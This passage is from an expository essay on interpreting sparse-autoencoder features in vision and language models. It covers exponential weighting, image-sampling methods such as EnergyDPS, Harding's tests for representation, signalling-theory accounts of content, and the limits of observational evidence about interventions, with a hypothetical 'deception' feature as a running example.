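| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

Exponential weighting did better in every comparison. It also put less weight just above the threshold, though the difference was tiny at an average of 5 (1.01% against 1.03%). The largest change in this test moved only 3.5% of the probability, although Zhou and colleagues warn that small changes in a threshold can produce very different pictures of a feature. The toy score has a natural average of 4, halfway up its range. An SAE feature is inactive on most images, so the toy score can't show how much a large share of inactive images would matter.

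### From a distribution to pictures

People can't inspect a distribution over images directly, so they need samples from it. Zhou and colleagues argue that the usual ways of producing example images all distort that distribution.

Retrieval picks the most strongly activating images from a dataset, which is a cut-off on a finite pool. Weighting the pool exponentially only partly fixes this. In a pool of 100 images, the three-level feature would typically have one image with an activation of 2, and that image would receive about 39% of the weight. As β grows, all the weight goes to whichever images happen to score highest. A bigger pool helps, and retrieval has the advantage of showing only real images.

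Feature visualisation by optimisation creates an image instead. It starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase

s(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its strength. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, describe a long series of attempts to keep such images recognisable. Early methods used blurring or required the activation to survive small transformations of the image. A more recent one, MACO, breaks the image into spatial frequencies, fixes their magnitudes to those of a typical image and optimises only their phases.

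The image that maximises this expression is the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty replaces p, so the result reflects the designer's idea of a natural image. A peak can also be very atypical of its distribution when there are many dimensions, and images have many thousands. For example, a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions is densest at its centre, but samples from it typically lie about 10 units away, and fewer than one in a million lies within 5 units.

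Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes optimised images in the same way as natural ones. They used the output units of Inception-V1, an image classifier, because each unit's intended meaning is known. For each class, they compared the activations that an optimised image produced in every layer with those produced by photographs from the class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose in the last third.

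Geirhos and colleagues also proved that an optimised image guarantees very little about a unit's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose someone knows the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and both values. For a neural network with no further restrictions, no method can use this information to guarantee a more accurate prediction of the unit's activation on a new input than the midpoint of the two values. No method can even guarantee to identify which extreme the new activation is closer to. This is a worst-case result, so optimised images may still be useful in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to explore hypotheses but not to confirm them. They also built networks whose optimised images were unrelated to how the networks behaved on photographs.

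VITAL, a method from Görgün and colleagues, adjusts an image until the activations inside the network are distributed similarly to those for a set of real reference images, rather than maximising the activation. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the intended class in 67% of VITAL's images for one network, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, VITAL's images were also easier to recognise. But for a unit inside the network, the reference images are patches that activate it strongly, so any bias in that selection carries over to the result.

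Another approach uses a model that generates images from text. DiffExplainer adjusts the numerical representation of a prompt until the generated images activate the feature. This keeps the images fairly natural, but it can only reach distributions that some prompt produces. If none of these is close to q_β, even the best of them is worse than q_β, and Zhou and colleagues show that its extra divergence from p is at least the divergence between it and q_β. A feature for a texture that has no name could be hard to activate this way. They also tried DEXTER, which searches over ordinary words. Its best result for one feature had an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

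Adding a text-based goal can also change what the images depict. Zhou and colleagues generated images that activated a feature and also matched a prompt about a great white shark. They kept the activation between about 16 and 18 while the match with the prompt rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed greatly. An image can therefore activate a feature strongly even when most of what it depicts comes from another source, such as a prompt.

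### Sampling with a guided diffusion model

Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. Their method, EnergyDPS, starts from pure noise and repeats four operations:

1. The diffusion model predicts what the finished image will look like.
2. The vision model computes the feature's activation on that prediction.
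3. The sampler takes an ordinary denoising step.
4. It then shifts the image slightly in the direction that would most increase the activation from step 2.

The size of the shift depends on β. The diffusion model approximates p, and the shifts are meant to multiply it by exp(βs(x)). This needs no extra training, so the same sampler works for any feature whose activation changes smoothly with the image.

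Zhou and colleagues prove that a guided diffusion process can sample exactly from q_β if it uses the right correction at every noise level. But that correction depends on the distribution q_β becomes when noise is added, which nobody knows in advance. EnergyDPS approximates the correction with the activation on the predicted image. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a separate network to learn the correction, which took 500,000 training steps for images 256 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues would need a new network for each feature and strength, and they think this would take too much computation for thousands of features.

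The sampler they ran therefore differs from the ideal one their proof covers. It also turns off the guidance whenever the activation exceeds a cap, which prevents extreme images but departs further from the formula. Because a feature has a separate activation at each position in an image, they use a weighted combination of the highest and the average activation as s(x).

Research on image restoration gives more reason for caution. EnergyDPS adapts diffusion posterior sampling, a method for recovering an image from a damaged copy. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, found that the method's images were good but much less varied than those from a model trained for the task. They concluded that it behaves more like a search for the most probable image than like sampling. *Local MAP Sampling for Diffusion Models* (2025) argues instead that the method targets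 the full distribution and coincides with a step-by-step search for the most probable image only in special, Gaussian cases. Even so, *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) constructs simple examples in which the sampler misses the correct distribution completely.

None of these papers tested EnergyDPS, and guiding by a feature may work better or worse than guiding by a damaged image. If EnergyDPS tends to search for peaks, its images could be natural and strongly activating but still cover too little of what the feature responds to. That would undermine the reason for defining meaning by a distribution.

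In the toy problem with four clusters, EnergyDPS stayed closer to p than retrieval or optimisation at each average score. But EnergyDPS had two advantages in this comparison. It used the exact formula for denoising, which doesn't exist for photographs, and the optimisation method used a penalty that favoured points higher up in the plane and had no connection to the clusters that made up p.

### The test on DINOv3

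The main experiment used DINOv3, a large vision model. Zhou and colleagues trained an SAE variant on one of its middle layers and randomly selected 100 features with high activations. For each feature, they generated images with MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS, tuning the methods to reach similar average activations (16.5, 15.3 and 16.2).

Raters saw four images at a time in a grid, without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (a very clear one). There were four human raters and two AI models:

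| Method | Humans | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The human averages appear to leave out one of the four raters. They match the averages of the first three raters in the detailed results, and including the fourth gives 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS. This doesn't change the conclusion, since all six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest score. But the human raters disagreed widely about the size of its lead over MACO. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

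This is good evidence that EnergyDPS makes clearer pictures than the other two methods, but much weaker evidence for exponential weighting as a definition of meaning. The raters didn't score the top images from the dataset, which most researchers would otherwise use, and no condition compared exponential weighting with a cut-off using the same sampler. The scores also measure only whether four images share a clear concept, not whether it is the right concept for the feature. Asking people to predict the feature's activation on new photographs from the descriptions could test that.

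Another experiment shows more directly why it helps to look beyond the strongest activations. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one feature at increasing activation strengths. The low-activation images showed green surfaces and line markings, as on a tennis court, often without a ball. At high activations, the images consistently showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied. Someone who saw only the strongest images would probably label the feature "tennis ball" and miss its response to courts. This is only one example. A researcher could also find the pattern by sampling real images from several bands of activation, as Bricken and colleagues did with text.

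### The image prior and the rest of the network

Since q_β multiplies p by a weight, it can't include an image that p rules out. If a feature responds most strongly to a pattern that never occurs in photographs, a good sampler for q_β will not show it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss such evidence even when it matters to the model. Someone looking for inputs an attacker might use has reason to prefer an optimised image, however strange it looks.

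The diffusion model also has its own gaps and biases. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. Neither measure shows how much the apparent meaning of the features changed. Görgün and colleagues raise the general problem that, when a generative model is used to visualise features, it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator. Visualising the same feature with several generators would help to separate the two.

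Both q_β and the cut-off distribution are calculated from p and s alone, so neither depends on what the network does with the feature. If two networks are identical up to the layer where the feature is active, but the later layers of one ignore it, the feature has the same s(x) in both, and therefore the same exponentially weighted distribution for every β. Zhou and colleagues' method can improve an observational account of a feature, but it can't replace an intervention.

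### Exponential weighting for text

The formula for exponential weighting applies unchanged to text, where p is the distribution of text in a corpus or from a language model. Sampling is harder because text consists of discrete tokens, so one can't adjust a word slightly to raise the activation.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, introduced a search method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It repeatedly changes tokens in a prompt to increase the feature's activation while keeping the text fluent. For a prompt of n tokens, its objective is in effect

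s(x) + (λ/n) log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the language model gives the prompt. If λ equals n/β, this is the logarithm of p(x) exp(βs(x)) divided by β. For prompts of a fixed length, EPO is therefore looking for the peak of an exponentially weighted distribution. It keeps several prompts with different values of λ, ranging from fluent text with a weak activation to garbled text with a strong one.

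*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) introduces a search that builds prompts from likely tokens and then alternates between two ways of replacing them. The search outperformed EPO and two other methods on SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. *ContextBench* (2025) tests further variants of EPO, including one that keeps the most strongly activating tokens and has another model rewrite the words around them. All of these methods search for good prompts rather than drawing passages in proportion to their exponential weights.

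A researcher with a fixed corpus can calculate the weights directly. In the example with 10,000 passages, suppose the feature has an activation of 3 on the 90 deceptive passages where it fires and 1 on the other 180. The average activation over these 270 passages is 1.67. Exponential weighting with the same average gives a weight of about 140 to each of the 90 deceptive passages, about 5.2 to each of the other 180 and 1 to each silent passage. Deceptive passages then make up 54% of the distribution, compared with 33% under the cut-off, and silent passages make up 42%.

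The feature looks more closely tied to deception under exponential weighting because its strongest activations are all on deceptive passages, which the cut-off hides. But a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature fires still has a precision of one third, not 54%.

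## A feature's meaning as information that is used and can be wrong

Suppose one feature fires on every lie in a corpus, but later layers don't use it. Suppose another makes a model write accusations whenever a researcher amplifies it, but fires at random on natural text. The observational definition would name the first feature "deception", and the interventional definition might give the second the same name, but the name seems wrong for both. Many philosophers of cognitive science therefore require that a representation carry information about something, that the system use that information, and that the representation be capable of being wrong.

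The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, illustrates why with an invented mistake. A version of BERT that judges grammar rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. For this explanation to be true, some internal state must meet three criteria:

- Information: the state carries information about parts of speech.
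- Use: the model uses that information in judging the sentence.
- Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about a particular word.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions, but thinks researchers could use them as rough conditions in many experiments.

### Information and use

The tests begin with a task, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. To test for information about a property Z, one trains a probe on the internal state h and measures its average loss on new inputs. The loss puts a lower bound on the mutual information:

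I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand. For the example feature, a probe recovers the 0.045 bits found with Skyrms's measure if it gives deception a probability of 33% when the feature fires and 0.1% when it doesn't.

To test whether a network uses some information, we remove the information and check whether the output gets worse. But nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so it's unclear what would remove it for them. Harding uses probes as proxies for the later layers, including every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the layers' own decoding. For example, one might allow only linear probes, or only the smallest probe that reaches a given accuracy.

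An edit that turns h into a(h) meets the ablate condition if every proxy g becomes less certain about Z:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

It also has to meet a control condition, which protects every other property Y. For each proxy g′ for Y,

KL(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0

An edit that meets both conditions is an ablate intervention. The model uses the information if this intervention worsens its output in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If ablating the subject's grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" and "were" in the same 99-to-1 ratio, its output may be worse, but the edit has left the number information intact and damaged something else.

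Zero-ablating a feature doesn't always meet Harding's ablate condition, because whether the edit removes information depends on the task's inputs. When the example feature fires, the probe above gives deception a probability of 33%, and its uncertainty is 0.92 bits. Setting the activation to zero lowers the probability to 0.1% and the uncertainty to 0.01 bits. The probe becomes more certain because an inactive feature is strong evidence of honesty. If half the passages in the task were deceptive, the same edit would lower the probability from 98% to 9% and raise the uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.44 bits, so it would meet the condition.

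### Testing for error

A modify intervention moves the proxies towards a chosen distribution q instead of making them less certain:

KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(q ‖ g(h))

The control condition applies as before. If q is the true answer, the edit is a correct intervention. A state misrepresents the property if a correct intervention on the state improves the output in an expected way. In the grammar example, one would edit the state until the proxies classed "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether BERT gave a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

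The same test could be run on the 180 passages without deception on which the example feature fires. Suppose one of them describes a conjuring trick, and the model wrongly answers yes when asked whether the conjurer is cheating anyone. Turning the feature off moves the proxy towards the truth. If the model now answers correctly, and the edit changed nothing else, the firing misrepresented the passage. If the answer stays the same, the test gives no evidence of misrepresentation. If the model also can no longer say how the trick works, the edit has failed the control condition, and the feature may carry information about concealment in general.

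### Approximating the interventions

No experiment can check every proxy or every other property. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample. Researchers can also set random entries of the state to zero while training a probe, which makes the probe more likely to find all the places that hold the information. For the control condition, they can protect the properties that appear in plausible explanations of the output, keep the edit small, and compare its side effects with those of random edits of the same size. When two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can separate them, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the model represents.

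Existing methods fall short of these interventions in different ways. Copying a state from another input assumes that the other state is correct, which is part of what a test for misrepresentation should establish. Iterative null space projection trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until no linear probe can find the property. A non-linear probe may still find it, and the removed directions may also have carried other properties. Gradient-based methods adjust the state step by step until a probe's prediction changes. Harding proposes adding a penalty whenever the predictions of probes for other properties change too.

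Experiments confirm that the two conditions conflict. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that every leading method it tested traded off completeness (how fully it changed the target property) against selectivity (how little it changed other properties). Interventions that changed a property to a different value were more complete and reliable than those that removed it, which suggests that they are easier to approximate. The most reliable methods also had the most consistent effects on the model's behaviour.

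*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) defines reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so perfect completeness with a selectivity of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.67. It reports perfect completeness for a new method and, with some exceptions, higher reliability than three older methods. But it measures selectivity by how little a validation probe's predictions change, and the model's later layers may process the state differently from the probe.

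### Why statistics alone leave no room for error

Suppose a feature fires on lies in novels as often as on lies in emails. If the actual probabilities fix the feature's meaning, its firings on novels help determine that meaning, so they are not mistakes, though someone who has labelled the feature "the writer is lying" will want to call them that. The feature has correctly detected something wider, such as "lying occurs in the text".

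Jonathan Birch proves a version of this for Skyrms's theory in *Propositional content in signalling systems*. Skyrms derives a proposition from his list of log ratios by using "or" to join all the states that the signal doesn't rule out. This proposition is false only if someone sends the signal s in a state w that it rules out. Ruling out w means that p(w | s) = 0, but sending s in w means that p(w | s) > 0, so no signal can ever be false. The example feature rules out neither deception nor its absence, so its proposition is the empty "deception or no deception".

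One could try to fix this by treating a state as ruled out if its probability falls below, say, 1%. Birch rejects this fix because a signal could then convey two claims without conveying their conjunction. For example, if a signal makes each of two independent claims 99.2% likely, their conjunction is only 98.4% likely. The fix also wouldn't help the example feature, since a third of its firings are on deceptive passages and two thirds are not.

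### Birch's repair

Birch proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable state of the signalling game in which each state of the world has its own signal. In one of his examples, a needy animal always signals for help and a healthy one sometimes does. Because the signal doesn't rule out health, Skyrms's theory assigns it no propositional content. With biologically plausible costs and benefits, only needy animals would signal at the nearest separating equilibrium. The signal therefore means "I am needy", and it is false when a healthy animal sends it.

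A simple count gives the same kind of result for the example feature. Of the 10,000 cases, 190 would have to change for the feature to fire on exactly the deceptive passages, and 9,810 for it to fire on exactly the non-deceptive ones. "Deception" is the nearer ideal, so all 180 firings on non-deceptive passages are errors.

But what the feature means, and which firings are errors, depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose the corpus has 150 passages about conjuring tricks, poker hands and other harmless concealment, and the feature fires on 120 of them. If the two states are "concealment of any kind" and "no concealment", the nearest ideal is "concealment", and only 60 firings are errors. If deception and harmless concealment are separate states, there are three states (those two and "neither"), but the feature can only fire or not fire, so no separating equilibrium exists.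 Birch finds the same difficulty with vervet monkeys, which sometimes give their leopard call for a cheetah. The call is false if leopards and cheetahs are different states, but true if the state is "large cat". He calls this the partition problem and leaves it unsolved.

Skyrms later accepted that content can differ from information. In *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019), a signal gets its content from contexts in which sender and receiver have common interests. "Wolf" would keep its meaning even if most cries of "wolf" came from bored boys. Skyrms and Barrett also object that the nearest separating equilibrium can assign a signal to a state in which nobody ever sends it. Their own proposal is less useful inside a neural network, because earlier and later layers train on the same loss, so there are no opposed interests to set aside. The proposal does allow for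 occasional mistakes around an equilibrium, but two thirds of the example feature's firings are mistakes, which is too many to count as occasional.

### Functional content

A vervet's snake call can mean "snake" even if most of the calls are false alarms, because running for the trees helps when there is a snake. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) uses this idea to define a signal's functional content as the states that help keep the signal in use by making the response to it beneficial.

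The baseline v̄ is the average payoff when the receiver ignores all signals and does whatever works best overall. Let v(w) be the payoff in state w from the receiver's response to signal s. If sender and receiver have the same payoffs, each state with v(w) above v̄ gets a weight proportional to

p(w | s) × [v(w) − v̄]

All other states get zero, and the weights add up to 1. If the payoffs differ, both must exceed their baselines, and the smaller gain counts.

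Suppose the later layers treat a passage as suspect when the example feature fires and as trustworthy when it doesn't. Under an invented scoring rule, suspicion earns 10 points on a deceptive passage and 0 on any other, while trust earns 1 point on an honest passage and 0 on a deceptive one. The baseline is the average score from trusting every passage, 0.99 points. Suspicion beats that baseline only on deceptive passages, so the feature's functional content is "deception", and its 180 firings on other passages are false.

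Now suppose that on harmless concealment, suspicion earns 4 points and trust earns nothing. The baseline falls to 0.975, and the weights become:

| Kind of passage | Share of firings | Payoff of suspicion | Gain over baseline | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 33% | 10 | 9.025 | 0.69 |
| Harmless concealment | 44% | 4 | 3.025 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 22% | 0 | none | 0 |

The functional content is now "deception or harmless concealment", and only 60 firings are false. The feature fires on the same passages in both versions. The payoffs determine which firings are errors, and activation records don't include the payoffs.

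The definition applies only at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains. Here, the earlier layers would do better if the feature stopped firing on the false cases, so we have to assume they can't distinguish those cases from the others. Shea and colleagues also acknowledge equilibria in which costly signals leave both sides worse off than no signals would. Their definition then assigns no content, even though the signals track the world.

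During a language model's initial training, a feature is useful if it improves prediction of the next token. Detecting a lie in a novel improves prediction in much the same way as detecting one in an email. If that benefit is what maintained the feature, its functional content includes fictional lies, and firing on a lie in a novel is not an error. In a monitor meant to catch real lies, the same firing would still be a false alarm.

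### One direction for reading and writing

Harding's tests use a probe to read a state and an edit to change it, and the probe and the edit may involve quite different vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives conditions under which one vector determines the other. The paper covers a model's last step, where the probability of word y after text x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Here λ(x) is the final internal state and γ(y) is a vector for the word.

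A concept in their sense is a contrast between pairs of words, such as king and queen or man and woman. Suppose the differences between the word vectors in all these pairs point in one direction, γ̄. Then the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are

λ · [γ(queen) − γ(king)] = α(λ · γ̄)

for some positive number α. The direction γ̄ therefore works as a linear probe. This is their measurement notion.

They define intervention with a vector λ̄ that, when added to the state, changes the concept without changing others. Adding cλ̄ changes the log-odds above by cα(λ̄ · γ̄), so λ̄ · γ̄ must be positive. For any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is French, the dot product of λ̄ with that concept's reading direction must be zero.

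The two vectors are usually different. Suppose, in two dimensions, the reading direction is (1, 0) for "female" and (1, 1) for "French", with α = 1. Adding (1, 0) to the state raises both log-odds by 1, so adding the gender probe's direction also makes French more likely. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds for "female" by 1 and leaves those for "French" unchanged.

Park and colleagues connect the two with a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that puts the reading directions of independently variable concepts at right angles. If a matrix M defines it, then

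λ̄ = Mγ̄

for every concept. In the two-dimensional example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) turns (1, 0) into (1, −1). For a real model, they use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

This result depends on the assumptions that concepts have two values, that the output word reveals which one holds, and that there are enough independently variable concepts to span the whole space. The paper's estimate of M also relies on such concepts being uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Even then, many matrices qualify, and the paper gives no principle for choosing among them. It also doesn't cover intermediate layers, where most SAE features are.

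Tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model mostly fitted the theory. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between paired words were much more closely aligned than the differences between random words. The French–Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the male–female direction didn't. For the prompt "Long live the", adding the vector for "female" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

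The right angles may be weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this kind of orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. This criticism doesn't apply to the steering results, which are evidence that the estimated directions do something specific.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why one must choose an inner product. If the coordinates of the internal state change, a steering vector and a probe have to change in different ways to work as before. No rule can convert every probe into a steering vector and stay consistent under all such changes. Choosing an inner product provides a rule, but the conversion then depends on that choice. They see this as a reason to state the inner product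 openly, so that critics can dispute it.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe adding a probe vector directly to a state as a "type mismatch". They instead convert the state into the average word vector under the model's predictions, add the probe vector to that average, and convert the result back into a state. Among all states with the desired probe reading, this one minimizes the KL divergence from the original predictions to the new ones. It also changes other concepts the least, provided the probe is accurate for every state and the predictions split cleanly into the concept and everything else.

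These theories don't explain how a feature could be wrong about a passage. Their concepts are properties of the model's next word, so a state that favours "queen" correctly represents what the model is likely to write, even if the text is about a king. Treating a deception feature as a description of the passage would still require something like Harding's test for misrepresentation.

### Whose task?

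Harding's test for use refers to a task, so critics could object that a feature's meaning depends on who picks the task. A model might use a feature when it answers questions about a character's honesty but not when it translates the same passage. Functional content raises a similar question about which payoffs count. The philosopher Frances Egan has argued that the theory in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* contains an unrecognised pragmatic element and gives content no explanatory role.

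Harding accepts that representation, as she defines it, is relative to a task so that she doesn't have to settle whether a model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. If they do, we still wouldn't know which properties they represent. If they don't, researchers would still need a principled way to test explanations like the one about "waltzes".

What a feature represents depends on the task, but an experiment can still show that a proposed label is wrong once a researcher has fixed the task, the properties to protect and the measure of output. The label therefore needs to include the task, as in "represents deception when answering questions about a character's honesty". Public dictionaries of features rarely specify a task, and a result from one task gives only a hypothesis about the next.

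## Whether observation can tell what an intervention will do

Calcott and colleagues describe a small network whose activation records don't show what an intervention would do. Records that did show this would save a lot of work, because they are easy to reuse, while each intervention needs another run of the model.

The network is an organism with a sender and a receiver inside it. The sender detects whether some cue in the environment is on and copies the answer to two channels at once. One channel leads to the receiver, which acts whenever that channel is on. The other leads nowhere. If the cue is on 20% of the time, both channels are on exactly when the organism acts, and the mutual information between either channel and the act is

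0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.72 bits

No one could tell the channels apart by observing the undisturbed organism, because their activity never differs. An experimenter could tell them apart immediately by switching each on by hand, since the first makes the organism act and the second does nothing.

Calcott and colleagues build this experiment into the formula for mutual information. They call the result the average control of a signal S over an act A:

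Σ_w p(w) Σ_s p(s) Σ_a p(a | do(s), do(w)) log₂ [p(a | do(s), do(w)) / p(a | do(w))]

The experimenter holds the world in state w, switches the signal on and off at its natural frequency, and measures how well the setting predicts the act. When the cue is off, the organism acts 20% of the time, because the experimenter switches the first channel on 20% of the time. Setting the channel to "on" raises the probability of acting from 0.2 to 1, which is worth log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. (The paper prints this ratio as 1/0.8, apparently by mistake.) Setting it to "off" raises the probability of not acting from 0.8 to 1, which is worth 0.32 bits. The weighted average is 0.72 bits, and it is the same when the cue is on. Setting the second channel doesn't change any probability, so its average control is 0.

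The two measures can also differ when both channels can affect the act. In another version, a second cue determines which channel reaches the receiver. If the first cue is on half the time, each channel has 1 bit of mutual information with the act, however often the second cue selects it. But if the second cue selects the second channel 99% of the time, that channel has 0.99 bits of average control and the first has 0.01.

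Someone who only wants to predict the organism's behaviour can use either channel. Calcott and colleagues give the example of a predator, which could exploit the useless channel just as well as the useful one. The same is true of a monitor that reads a feature, but the difference matters to someone who plans to edit the feature.

### Attribution

A language model has thousands of channels, and nobody knows in advance how the later layers use them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine when records of a feature's activation determine the effect of editing it. Let H be the internal state at every token after the first, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the change that an edit makes to the state. The edit's attribution is

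α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) gives how fast the output changes as each entry of the state changes. Multiplying it by the edit Δ gives the effect the edit would have if the output kept changing at those rates, and E averages this over prompts. With steering, Δ is the same on every prompt, but with zero-ablation it varies with the feature's activation.

Attribution relies on a gradient, and computing one takes a single backward pass through the model, as in training, with no edit. Attribution is still not an observational quantity in the sense used here, because calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, not just a table of states and outputs.

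For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". For questions of this kind, Guo and colleagues used FDFI, a statistical method that estimates each feature's importance for predicting the output while allowing for correlations between features. It selected 39 features. Ablating the top-ranked one raised the probability of "Turkish" only to 35.3%. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Gradient attribution predicted both results well. It predicted changes in log-probability of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201. The researchers chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to have done better than FDFI, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

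### What the records leave open

Suppose a model's internal state has two entries, and the recorded states are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. Because the second entry is always zero, the output could equal the first entry, the first entry plus 50 times the second, or the first entry minus 50 times the second. Adding (0, 1) to the state would change the output by 0, 50 or −50, and we can't tell which from the records.

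Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let V be the set of all directions that one can build by combining differences between observed states. Take any vector ζ at right angles to V and any observed state x₁, and define a second possible model:

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

For an observed state x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and both models give the same output. Every correlation, probe coefficient and difference between group averages is therefore the same for both. But the gradient of the second model is ∇F + ζ, and its attribution is

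α + ū · ζ

where ū is the average edit. If ū has any component outside V, one can point ζ along that component and scale it to give the attribution any value, positive or negative. In that case, no statistic calculated from the recorded states and outputs can determine the size of the edit's effect, or even its sign.

The proof assumes that F_ζ is a possible model, so someone who could rule out such models on other grounds might still learn from observation what an intervention will do. The proof also applies only to edits that go outside V. In the experiments, Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, so V had at most ten dimensions out of many thousands. The median share of a steering edit that lay outside V was over 99.9%, but this is almost inevitable with so few prompts. It doesn't show that the states produced by all natural text miss so much of the space. If natural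 states filled the whole space, a complete record of states and outputs would determine the gradients too.

Nobody has such a record, and a correlation or a probe would discard most of it anyway. The proof therefore shows why observation can't guarantee an answer, but not how far wrong a typical observational statistic will be.

### Three ways for a probe to be wrong

To compare the two kinds of evidence, Guo and colleagues turn observation into a prediction about an edit. They fit a straight line that predicts the model's output from the component of its internal state along the feature's decoder direction, measured at the last token of the prompt. The slope of this line is the probe coefficient β. Multiplying β by the average change that an edit makes to that component gives the probe's predicted effect, ρ. The gap between prediction and attribution is exactly

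ρ − α = s + c − e

The first term, s, is the Stein residual. It arises because a line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the model's local slope on each prompt. The second, c, is the omitted-variable term. Other parts of the state may vary with the component the probe reads. The probe's slope then includes their effects, but the edit doesn't change those parts. The third, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient, which matters when the edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it.

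Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. In the first and third, the two states are equally likely:

| Main source of the gap | State | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | (X, X) | x₂ | add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

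In the first row, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve x³ has a slope of 3 at both points. The second row is structured like the organism with two channels. Both entries of the state always equal X, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but editing that entry doesn't change the output.

The third row is a zero-ablation. The gradient is 0 when the state is 0 and 1 when the state is 2, so attribution predicts changes of 0 and −2, which average −1. But the curve flattens as the state falls from 2 to 0, so the output on that prompt drops by only 1. The actual average effect is −½, which the probe predicts exactly. Attribution is more reliable for small edits, and setting a large activation to zero isn't always one.

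For features that rarely fire, the covariance can make up most of the attribution. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 1% of prompts, and the output changes at a rate of 1 per unit of activation on those prompts and not at all on the others. The average edit is −0.1 and the average gradient is 0.01, so their product is −0.001. The attribution is −0.1, a hundred times as large. In the experiments, the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17% to 52% of the ablations, depending on the model.

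### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, adding numbers and working out who received an object in a story. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to test them. They fitted the probes within groups of prompts that had the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted across groups would mostly learn to distinguish the answers.

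For features selected by FDFI, the results were:

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
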